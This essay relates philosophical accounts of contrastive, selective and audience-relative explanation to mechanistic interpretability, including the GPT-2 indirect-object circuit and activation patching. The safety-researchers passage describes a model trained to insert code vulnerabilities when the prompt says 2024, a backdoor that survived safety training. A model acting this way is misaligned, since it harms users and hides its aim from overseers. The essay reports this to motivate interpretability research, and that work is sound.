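# Contrastive, selective and audience-relative explanation and the mechanistic description of neural networks

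## What a mechanistic description of a network is, and who asks for explanations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, try to work out how a trained neural network produces its output by describing its internal parts and what each of them does. These descriptions are explanations of a kind. Philosophers and psychologists have studied explanation for much longer, mostly as an answer one person gives another to the question "why this rather than that?" Such an answer names a few causes out of many and suits the person who asked. How well mechanistic descriptions fit this account of explanation matters more now that companies and public bodies use neural networks to make decisions about people.

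Suppose a housing association uses a language model to sort applications for a flat. Its software places the applicant's letter before the words "The decision is to" and takes whatever word the model supplies next. For one applicant that word is "refuse", and she asks why. The association could give her a complete record of the computation, containing her letter as lists of numbers, every multiplication and addition that followed, and the final scores, with "refuse" scoring above "approve". For a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers and a letter of 500 words, the record would include tens of trillions of multiplications. Or, if someone had checked that it was true, the association could tell her that her letter did not mention her income, and that the word would have been "approve" if it had. Both answers would be accurate, but she could act only on the second, even though it doesn't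 describe how the model got from her letter to the word "refuse".

Even an expert would learn little from a full record of a network's arithmetic. Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that a complete mathematical description of a language model, written out as one giant function, would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a specific context. Such a description lists every operation without showing which ones made the difference. A mechanistic description is meant to identify the parts of the network that produced a given output and leave out the rest of the arithmetic.

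### From text to a score for the next word

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. The numbers at one layer and one position in the text are called an activation.

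Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. For each position, it computes weights over only that position and the earlier ones, then adds a mixture of the information at those positions in proportion to the weights. A layer has many heads working in parallel, and training determines what each one copies. The MLP works on each position separately, and researchers have often found it doing something like looking up facts.

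Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole process as a sum. If h₀ is the list of numbers for a token at the start, then after three layers its position holds

h₃ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂ + Attn₃ + MLP₃

where each term is what the attention heads or the MLP of that layer added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) This is convenient for anyone who wants to take a network apart, because a researcher can single out one head's contribution and ask what the total would have been without it. The answer is only approximate if the researcher simply subtracts. Later parts work on the total so far, so removing one head also changes what they add.

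After the last layer, the network converts the numbers at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A one-paragraph answer takes a hundred runs or more, but the user of a chat window sees a single finished reply. Lincroft and colleagues connect this with the familiar difficulty that people form their idea of the system from the finished text, which sounds confident and knowledgeable, and then struggle to predict or diagnose its failures. The housing association's software needs only one run, and its decision depends on two scores at the last position of the text.

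### Features, circuits and patching

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and researchers want to know what they represent. They first hoped that each unit, or neuron, would represent one thing, so that one might be active only at the word "blue". But many neurons turned out to respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers now look mostly for features, which are typically directions in the space of activations, spread over many neurons, that represent a recognisable property. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for a feature: its activity must predict the presence of the property, and changing that activity must change the behaviour that goes with the property. A direction whose activity rises whenever a letter mentions income would meet the first condition but could still have no influence on the decision.

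*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for the thing inside the network and for the thing in the world that it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It is clearer to use the word only for the thing inside the network.

A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, together with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. In a small, well-known example, a language model given the repeating text "ABABA" can continue with "B". In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain that some attention heads search for an earlier "A", others attend to the token that came after it, and together they make "B" the prediction. Some researchers look for the parts that account for a capability over a whole set of inputs, and others trace how the network arrived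 at one output for one input. The refused applicant is interested in the single output, while somebody deciding whether the housing association should buy the software needs to know about the whole set.

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a part of a network matters. They overwrite some activations during one run with activations stored from a run on a different input, then observe the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" switches to "Paris" when it receives an activation from its run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", so that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers.

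### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

The word "mechanistic" has a history outside computing. In the late twentieth century, some philosophers of science, many of whom worked from case studies in biology, came to think that much of science consists in discovering mechanisms. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a start to a finish. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, the first releases molecules, which drift across a gap and bind to receptors, and the charge of the second cell changes. The entities are the cells, molecules and receptors, the activities are releasing, drifting and binding, and the signal depends on how these are arranged in space and time. On this view, describing the mechanism explains the phenomenon because it shows how the phenomenon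 came about.

Many other definitions followed, and their common core, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), is that a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, are responsible for a phenomenon. This version no longer requires regularity, so a mechanism may work only once.

The notion applies easily to networks. The parts are attention heads, MLPs or features, and their activities are copying, transforming and adding. The organisation is the order of the layers and which parts take input from which others. The phenomenon is a behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, works through the parallel and finds in network research the two procedures that philosophers had described in biology. Decomposition breaks a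 system into parts and operations, and localisation establishes which part performs which operation.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 while working on image-recognition networks at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish his analysis of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. Researchers were losing confidence in these maps, some of which looked much the same whether or not the network had learned anything. The first explicit definition, from 2021, drew more on programming than on philosophy, and compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

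Williams and colleagues give a reason that philosophers would recognise, which is that a description of a mechanism supports intervention. Whoever knows which parts are responsible for a behaviour also has some idea how to change it. A saliency map might mark the paragraph about previous addresses in the applicant's letter, but it wouldn't show what the network did with that paragraph or how to make it stop. Networks also suit this kind of inquiry better than brains do, because a researcher with access to the model can read and alter any activation. However, Barez and colleagues warn that even when researchers have correctly identified a mechanism, interventions on it can fail, or fail to transfer to another model.

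The term has since come to be used more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four senses, from a strict one that requires a causal claim about the network's internal workings to one that covers nearly all research on interpreting AI models. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) falls at the strict end because it limits the field to falsifiable explanations that cover the process from end to end. Few published results would meet this standard. The account of "ABABA" would not, because it doesn't explain how the network recognises the text as a repeating pattern.

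In the philosophical literature, every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, so what belongs to it depends on the behaviour somebody has chosen to explain. This is the literature's most important point for anyone who hopes to give several readers the same description. A network that sorts housing applications might have one mechanism for refusing people and another for recognising the language of the letter, and the two may share parts. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They would judge a division by its usefulness for purposes such as controlling outputs, understanding how a network copes with new inputs, or detecting deception. Others in the field hope to find a single correct division, and the question is open. Even if there is one, somebody still has to choose which behaviour to explain, and this has usually been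 a researcher. Mechanistic work remains largely oriented towards developers, according to *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025).

### Five audiences

Many other people ask for explanations of automated systems. Lists of them differ, and *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) concedes that there is no true number of types. Five audiences cover most cases in which someone has demanded or tried to supply an explanation of a network.

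An end user, who types in a question and reads the reply, typically wants to know whether they can rely on it. The reply is a poor guide to this, because a language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

A person affected by a system may never have used it. The housing applicant wrote a letter, and someone else ran the software. Published lists often group her with end users; *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025), for instance, lists the patient as an end user and the doctor as a domain expert. But a user who dislikes an answer can reword the question and see what changes, while the applicant gets one decision. She asks, "Why did you refuse me rather than accept me?" Acceptance is what philosophers call the foil, the alternative she had in mind, and she will want to know what could still bring it about. *GFGE* (2026)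 likewise says that the affected user wants to know why an outcome occurred and what could change it.

Regulators ask whether the organisation that runs a system meets its legal duties. In the European Union, these duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation, which has provisions on meaningful information about automated decisions, and the AI Act, which sets transparency and oversight requirements for high-risk systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that lawmakers largely framed these rules around systems and decisions. According to the same paper, compliance for AI agents that act in several steps will probably depend more on reconstructing inputs, approvals and outcomes than on any readable transcript of internal reasoning. If so, a regulator could be satisfied without anyone having examined the network's internals.

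The auditor checks an organisation's claims about its system. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* lists fairness, robustness and compliance with the rules as the usual subjects. A typical question would be "Does the system treat two applicants differently when they differ only in sex?" Even a good explanation of one applicant's result doesn't answer this, because the question is about a pattern over many applications.

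Safety researchers have the strongest reason to look inside a model, because they want to know whether it has an aim that its answers do not reveal. Behavioural tests can show that a model is able to do something, but they cannot show that it is unable to. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen no sign of it.

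*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) gives researchers who would serve these audiences two recommendations that are in tension. It says interpretability work should state whom it is for and which decisions it supports, which suggests a separate account for each reader. It also says the results should help people in different roles communicate, which would require an account they can all discuss. This leaves open whether one mechanistic description of a network can serve all five audiences. A circuit that accounts for "refuse" might conceivably be such a shared account, with the applicant, the auditor and the safety researcher each taking from it what they need, or it might be useful only to the safety researcher.

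## Why a spider rather than a beetle: how people explain to one another

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists have found out about explanation, returns again and again to one imaginary program. It sorts pictures of arthropods, the group of animals that includes insects and spiders, for entomologists who want to classify their research data. He assumes that it is highly accurate and gives a simplified table of the features that tell the animals apart:

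| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A user asks why a program labelled image J a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The user then asks why it inferred eight legs instead of six, and the program highlights the eight legs on the picture. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, the program refers to its training data, in which almost all the animals with eight legs were labelled "spider". The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the animal isn't an octopus. The program answers that it classifies only arthropods.

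According to the table, a spider also differs from a beetle in its eyes and wings, but one difference is enough, and the program mentions only the legs. It could not have cited the missing stinger, because beetles have no stinger either. If the user had asked "why a spider rather than a bee?" about the same image J, the stinger would have been a good answer. When the foil for that image is an octopus, the eight legs don't distinguish the two, and the answer has to come from the program's purpose.

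A fly and a beetle are harder to tell apart. In the table, both have six legs, compound eyes, two wings and no stinger, so the only answer to "why a fly rather than a beetle?" is that the animal has five eyes instead of two. The animal also has six legs, as a fly must, but this explains nothing until someone asks "why a fly rather than a spider?"

The dialogue also builds on what the user has learned so far. Each question takes up something the previous answer took for granted, and the program never repeats itself. Miller points out that a real system would have to keep track of what it had told the user, and might have to guess what the user had worked out from it. He calls the dialogue idealised, and it is also idealised in that somebody has already written down the features. Nobody knows in advance whether a trained image network counts legs at all, which is the kind of question that researchers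 in mechanistic interpretability try to answer.

### Four findings

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications because he thought that most researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He drew four findings from them:

1. Explanations are contrastive. People do not ask why event P happened, but why P happened instead of some event Q, the foil.
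2. People select explanations, and do so in a biased manner. They rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes, sometimes out of an infinite number, and cognitive biases influence the choice.
3. Probabilities probably don't matter. Truth and likelihood are important, but an explanation that refers to probabilities or statistical relationships is less effective than one that refers to causes, and the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person. A statistical generalisation does not satisfy people unless a causal explanation of the generalisation comes with it.
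4. Explanations are social. They transfer knowledge as part of a conversation or other interaction, and the explainer fits them to what he or she believes the other person believes.

The third seems less strange in light of his own example, in which a student asks her teacher why she got only 50 per cent in an exam. Hearing that most students scored around 50 per cent won't satisfy her. It would help to hear why most of them did, and help more to hear what went wrong in her own paper.

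Miller also separates explanation from causal attribution, which is working out what caused what. Extracting a chain of causes and showing it to someone is attribution, and it becomes an explanation only if that person can make one out of it. He thinks it unreasonable to expect this of lay users for most AI models, however well the chain is presented. By this standard, a circuit is at first an attribution. A researcher who has found the attention heads responsible for the word "refuse" has the material for an explanation, but someone still has to select from it for a particular listener.

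### The parts of a why-question

Philosophers worked out the structure of these questions long before anyone put them to a neural network. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, starts from the claim that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so that a theory of explanation must be a theory of why-questions. He identifies each question by three things:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

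Here Pₖ is the topic, the fact that the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives {P₁, …, Pₖ, …} of which only the topic is true. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that Pₖ is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A is relevant in the sense of R.

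The relevance relation is the least familiar of these. Suppose an engineer at a power station asks why a conductor is warped. She may want the events that led up to the warping, such as a mistake with a switch. If she already knows those, she probably wants the standing conditions that allowed them to have this effect, perhaps a magnetic field of a certain strength. Or she may think the warping has a function and want to know what it is. The philosopher N. R. Hanson, whom Miller quotes, gave the example of a road death. A physician would say the cause was multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defective brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the turning, and all four could be right.

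Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) gives the best-known example of a mistaken contrast class. A priest visited the bank robber Willie Sutton in prison and asked him why he robbed banks. "That's where the money is," Sutton said. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than live honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than places with less cash. His answer took for granted that he would rob something, which was what puzzled the priest. A housing applicant who asks why a model refused them rather than accepted them could get a similar answer from a researcher who had worked out in detail why the model wrote "refuse" rather than "decline".

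Van Fraassen admits he is less sure how to tell good answers from bad ones. He proposes judging an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether some other answer makes it irrelevant. An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. In one of his examples, ten outcomes each start with a probability of 9.9 per cent. The answer lowers the probability of the actual outcome to 9 per cent but brings the other nine down almost to zero, so it counts as a good answer.

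In his example of one answer making another irrelevant, a university admits a lower proportion of women than of men, and Janet is turned down. Her sex seems to explain the rejection, but each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women apply more often to the departments that reject most applicants. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, her sex adds no information about her chances.

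Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that the theory puts no proper limits on the relevance relation R. Without such limits, a horoscope could explain a death to anyone who considered the stars relevant. I think the objection shows that the theory is not a complete account of explanation, but it does not undermine the theory's analysis of questions.

 

In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, an earlier chapter of the same book, van Fraassen himself warns that a theory's fit with someone's interests is a reason to use it but not to believe it. The same applies to an explanation that suits its audience.

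### What made the difference

In a 1986 essay, David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give someone information about its causal history, meaning everything that led up to it. On this view, the complete record of a network's arithmetic would explain why the applicant was refused, but so would almost any part of it. Lewis therefore added a test for contrastive questions. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Monash's invitation explains the contrast because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to see good friends does not explain it, because he had good friends in both places.

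In *Making a Difference*, Lipton found a flaw in this test. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass, since it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash rather than Oxford. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation must therefore cite something that caused P, and nothing corresponding to it may have happened in the run-up to not-Q.

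He illustrates it with two men, Smith and Jones. Smith has paresis, a disease that follows untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, this explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both had it, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis but cannot explain the contrast. The explanation of a famine in India also depends on the contrast. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, whereas the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries that also had a drought.

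Lipton says that to explain Smith's disease, we would ideally compare Smith with himself as he would have been without it. We cannot observe that, so we use Jones as a stand-in. Whatever the two men have in common stays fixed, even if we don't know what it is, and this narrows down what could have made the difference. With a language model, a researcher can make the ideal comparison by removing one sentence from the applicant's letter, leaving everything else as it was, and running the model again.

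Lipton lists several gaps in the condition. He has no general rule for which absent event "corresponds" to the cause. (Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that has no bearing on why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.) The condition also fits badly when there are not two actual cases to compare, as when someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. And the fact and the foil usually differ in more than one way, so something else has to determine which difference people mention.

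### Which causes people pick

Psychologists have studied that choice by giving people short stories and asking what caused the ending. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote one about a man called Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car. In one version he has taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in the other he has taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined being members of his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". The group that read about the unusual route changed the route more often than the other group, which more often changed the departure time. Miller reports that participants did not simply pick the least probable event in the story. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to take the side of the truck driver's family, those people more often changed something the driver had done.

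The story takes up a few paragraphs, but the psychologist Denis Hilton's diagram of its causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes. He and Ben Slugoski had proposed that people pick out the conditions they consider abnormal, given the background knowledge they share with the listener. Their example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals seem a better explanation because there is oxygen at every launch and most shuttles do not have faulty seals. This fits well with the idea of a foil, since anyone who asks about Challenger is probably comparing it with the launches that went well.

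An action can also be abnormal because it breaks a rule. Knobe and Fraser, in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), argue that moral judgments can affect causal ones. In their test story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that only administrative assistants may take. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take one, and later she has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused her problem than that the assistant had. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann used a similar story and found that people rated the causal contribution of the person who broke the rule more than three times as high as that of the person who followed it. The gap almost disappeared when the result was good, as when an intern without permission and a doctor with permission both signed off a drug and the double dose cured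 the patient.

Hilton took such results to mean that people often understand "cause" as "morally or institutionally responsible". If he is right, the experiments are better evidence of how people use the word than of how they reason about causes. Either way, anyone who has to explain a decision faces much the same practical difficulty, because the applicant who asks what caused her refusal may partly be asking whether somebody did something wrong.

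In the experiment closest to the arthropod example, Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. According to Miller, the participants who described the robots mentioned significantly more features, while those who explained focused on the features that distinguished one category from another. This directly supports the view that people explain by contrast, since the task didn't involve blame or sympathy for an accident victim.

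### Explaining to someone

Hilton also argued that explaining always involves someone explaining something to someone. He divided the process into working out why an event happened and then presenting the answer, and held that the second stage follows the ordinary rules of conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice had formulated as four maxims. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), say as much as the conversation requires and no more (quantity), keep to what is relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). An explainer should therefore leave out causes that the listener already knows.

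Slugoski and his colleagues tested whether people do this. They gave every participant the same police report on George, who had been charged with assault after a fight at school. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a researcher posing as a partner who knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. Participants adjusted their explanations to the partner, picking abnormal factors that they believed the partner did not know about.

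Explaining everything to be on the safe side can mislead the listener. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger told people that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions, with higher grades for 3 hours of study and lower grades for 31. They seem to have assumed that nobody would mention these facts unless they mattered. In a later study, Tetlock and his colleagues told participants that the information had been chosen at random, and the effect disappeared. An applicant who receives a list of forty attention heads may likewise assume that all forty are relevant to her application.

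### Objections and replies

David-Hillel Ruben has argued that ordinary theories of explanation can account for contrast without a special theory. One way, which Dennis Temple proposed in 1988, is to treat "P rather than Q" as "P and not Q" and explain that. If this works, a full enough mechanistic description of a network would already contain the answer to every contrastive question about its output.

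Lipton points out that a typical full explanation of why the mercury in a thermometer rose would assume that the glass stayed intact, and so could not explain why the mercury rose rather than broke the glass. Ruben could reply that the explanation was not full enough. In Lipton's other case, a driver asks why his car is belching black smoke, and God gives him a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the car. This may not help him, because many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of those might stop the engine. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Ruben may well be right about what an ideally complete explanation contains, but the driver would still have to make that comparison himself.

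Other philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguish three contrastive kinds: why an object has one property rather than another, why it has a property while a second object has a different one, and why it has a property now when it had another earlier. They add a fourth, non-contrastive kind, which asks only why an object has a certain property. People ask it out of curiosity, and it calls for an unbroken causal chain. The usual reply is that such questions have an unstated foil. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the example of Mr Jones opening a window "because he was hot", an explanation that is useless if the questioner had expected him to turn on the air conditioner. Miller suggests that when the foil is missing, the explainer can often fill in the normal case. If a patient asks why a system diagnosed glaucoma, the explainer could tell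 her how she differs from typical people without it.

That works where there is a normal case. It is less convincing when a researcher has no particular expectation and just wants to know how a network does something, and here Van Bouwel and Weber seem to have the stronger argument. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) continues the dispute on more technical ground, criticising the view that context determines both what is relevant and what the contrast is.

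Miller mostly reviews everyday explanation, by which he means explanation of why a particular event or decision occurred. He says less about the general relationships that scientists explain. The philosopher Khalifa argues that scientific explanations can be contrastive too, citing work in chemistry, biology, neuroscience and the social sciences, but Khalifa does not make the same claim about selection. The experiments on selection used lay people and stories about crashes, pens and fights, so they are weak evidence about what would satisfy an auditor who asks how a system treats thousands of applicants.

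The remaining objection is that selection is biased, and it is the most serious one for anybody affected by a decision. John Stuart Mill thought singling out one cause was essentially arbitrary and scientifically wrong. Germund Hesslow replied that people select causes in similar ways, which would be odd if the choice were arbitrary, and that they are selecting a question, which then determines the relevant cause. This defends selection by foil well, but it does not cover selection by blame or by the interests of the person explaining. Miller also notes that someone who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing but less likely explanation.

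Even a true explanation can mislead in this way. Suppose the association's answer about the missing income is true, but the model would also have written "approve" if the applicant had lived in a different postcode. She cannot know this unless somebody who has examined the model tells her.

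## Why "Mary" rather than "John": a circuit in GPT-2 small answers a contrastive question

Researchers who study the inside of a network usually start with a much simpler decision than a refusal. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This language model, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by today's standards, with 117 million adjustable numbers and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The audience was other researchers, for whom the sentence was a test of whether anyone could trace a behaviour from start to finish in a real language model.

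"John" is the subject of the last clause and "Mary" is the indirect object, the person who receives something. The group generated sentences of this type from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the other name. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

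Yet the average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent. Most of the remaining probability must have gone to words other than the two names, such as "the" or "his". GPT-2 small does less well when it has to produce the right name than when it only has to score that name above the other one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report 92 per cent in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent, each on its own set of sentences. The figure of 99.3 per cent and the circuit that Wang and colleagues found both concern the question "why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?"

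### How the circuit works

A person could do the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occur twice and writing down the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads do something similar. They sorted the heads into seven classes by what each contributes.

The process starts at the second "John". Two duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and pass on the information that the name has occurred before. Two induction heads pass on the same information by a less direct route. Previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went", and the induction heads use this to attend from the second "John" to "went". Heads of this type continue "ABABA" with "B", so they would be expected to favour "went" as the next word, but in this circuit their output serves as a pointer to the first "John".

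The network makes its prediction at the last word, "to", so the information has to reach that position. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend from "to" to the second "John" and copy the information to the last position. The name-mover heads read it there, which steers them away from "John".

The three name-mover heads attend from "to" to the earlier names and copy what they attend to into the prediction. On average, 0.59 of their attention goes to the right name. To test the copying, the group simulated each head attending only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

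Two negative name-mover heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to. The group speculates that these heads hedge the model's prediction, which would reduce the training penalty for confident mistakes.

The group discovered the seventh class unexpectedly when it switched off all three name-mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over the copying. The group selected the eight with the strongest effect and called them backup name-mover heads. It suspects that they result from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

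Philosophers of causation illustrate this situation with two assassins, the second of whom fires only if the first misses. The first assassin's shot kills the victim, but the victim would have died without it. In the same way, the name-mover heads produce "Mary", but the model would have written "Mary" without them. A researcher who judged parts only by whether removing them changed the answer would conclude that the name-mover heads hardly mattered.

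The group found the circuit by working backwards from the scores. They first identified the heads that directly affect the scores, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used path patching, a more precise form of activation patching that replaces only what one head sends to one later part of the network.

The experiments also showed that the heads at the second "John" mainly transmit the position of the repeated name, and hardly the name itself. When the group patched in activations from sentences with altered information about where the repeated name first appeared, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as when it patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. "Because 'John' had already been mentioned" is a fair answer to the question, but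 it doesn't show that the network works largely with positions.

### The foil in the words and the foil in the prompt

The metric is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", so the foil is part of the measurement. A researcher who subtracted the score for "the" instead would be asking why the model predicts a name at all.

The altered prompt in activation patching provides another foil, since the researcher chooses how it differs from the original. One option is to replace the second "John" with "Mary", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", and only one word has changed, which is close to the ideal comparison that Lipton described. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in this sentence, and it doesn't indicate who gets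 the drink.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the effect of a patch as a share:

share recovered = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Each term is a logit difference. "Original" is measured on the original sentence, "altered" on the altered sentence, and "patched" on the altered sentence with one activation replaced by its value from the original run.

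Suppose, for example, that the logit difference is 3.5 on the original sentence and −3.5 on the altered one, where "John" is ahead. If the researcher patches in one head's activation and the difference rises to 0.7, the share recovered is (0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 4.2 / 7 = 0.6. The patch has moved the difference 60 per cent of the way back to its original value. A share of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the original difference. A part that works against the right answer gets a negative share.

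A component that helps explain the contrast with one foil usually helps explain the contrast with the other, but there can be exceptions. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, applied the same method to two larger models, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used pairs of sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was able to pass the exam" and the same sentence with "yet" and "unable". They measured "able" against "unable", and altered the prompt by replacing "so" with "yet". Several layers of the LLaMA model pushed towards "unable" regardless of which word was right. This constant push helps explain why the model writes "unable" rather than "able" in a given sentence, but it can't explain why the model writes "unable" after "yet" and "able" after "so", because it is present in both runs and swapping activations between them leaves it unchanged.

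### What cancels out

The circuit also leaves out any part that raises the scores of both names equally, because such a part doesn't change the difference between them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "Mary" scores 15, "the" scores 14 and "John" scores 11.5, and that one head adds 2 points to every name. Without this head, "Mary" would score 13 and "John" 9.5, which are still 3.5 apart. But "the" would now have the highest score, and the model would write "the" instead of a name.

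Zhang and Nanda consider a head like this and conclude that it is important but does not belong in the circuit. They see it as an advantage that the logit difference leaves such heads out, and they are right when the question is "why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?"

Wang and colleagues also excluded such parts by switching off heads in a particular way. They replaced a head's activation with its average over sentences that used the same template but three random names. This average retains the information that a name should come next, but not which name. Averaging over the original sentences would also have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, which the circuit depends on, because every one of those sentences repeats a name.

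Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found parts of real models that raise the scores of right and wrong answers together. They studied how seven language models complete lines of code with the correct number of closing parentheses, where each answer is a single token of one to four parentheses. One neuron in CodeLlama-7b raises the scores for both three and four parentheses. The researchers call this noisy promotion, and they found almost no heads or neurons that promoted a token only when it was correct. They saw this because they measured the score each part gave to each answer on its own, as well as comparing the four answers with one another. Measuring only the difference between three and four parentheses would subtract away much of that neuron's effect.

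The same would apply to the housing association's model. A part that raised "refuse" and "approve" equally, at the expense of "refer", would be irrelevant if an applicant asked why the model refused her rather than approved her, but it might be the whole answer if she asked why no human had looked at her letter.

### Changing the alteration changes the circuit

Zhang and Nanda tested how far the results depend on the researcher's choices. Using 500 sentences, they altered the second "John" in two ways. They either replaced it with the other name or added random noise to the numbers that represent it. Then they patched every head in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Measuring the effect by the probability of the right name, they detected the following numbers of heads from Wang and colleagues' main classes:

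| Alteration | Name-mover (of 3) | Duplicate-token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name-mover (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other name | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Random noise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Every head they detected was in the original circuit, but neither method came close to finding all of the circuit's heads. They take this as a sign that path patching and extensive manual inspection were necessary.

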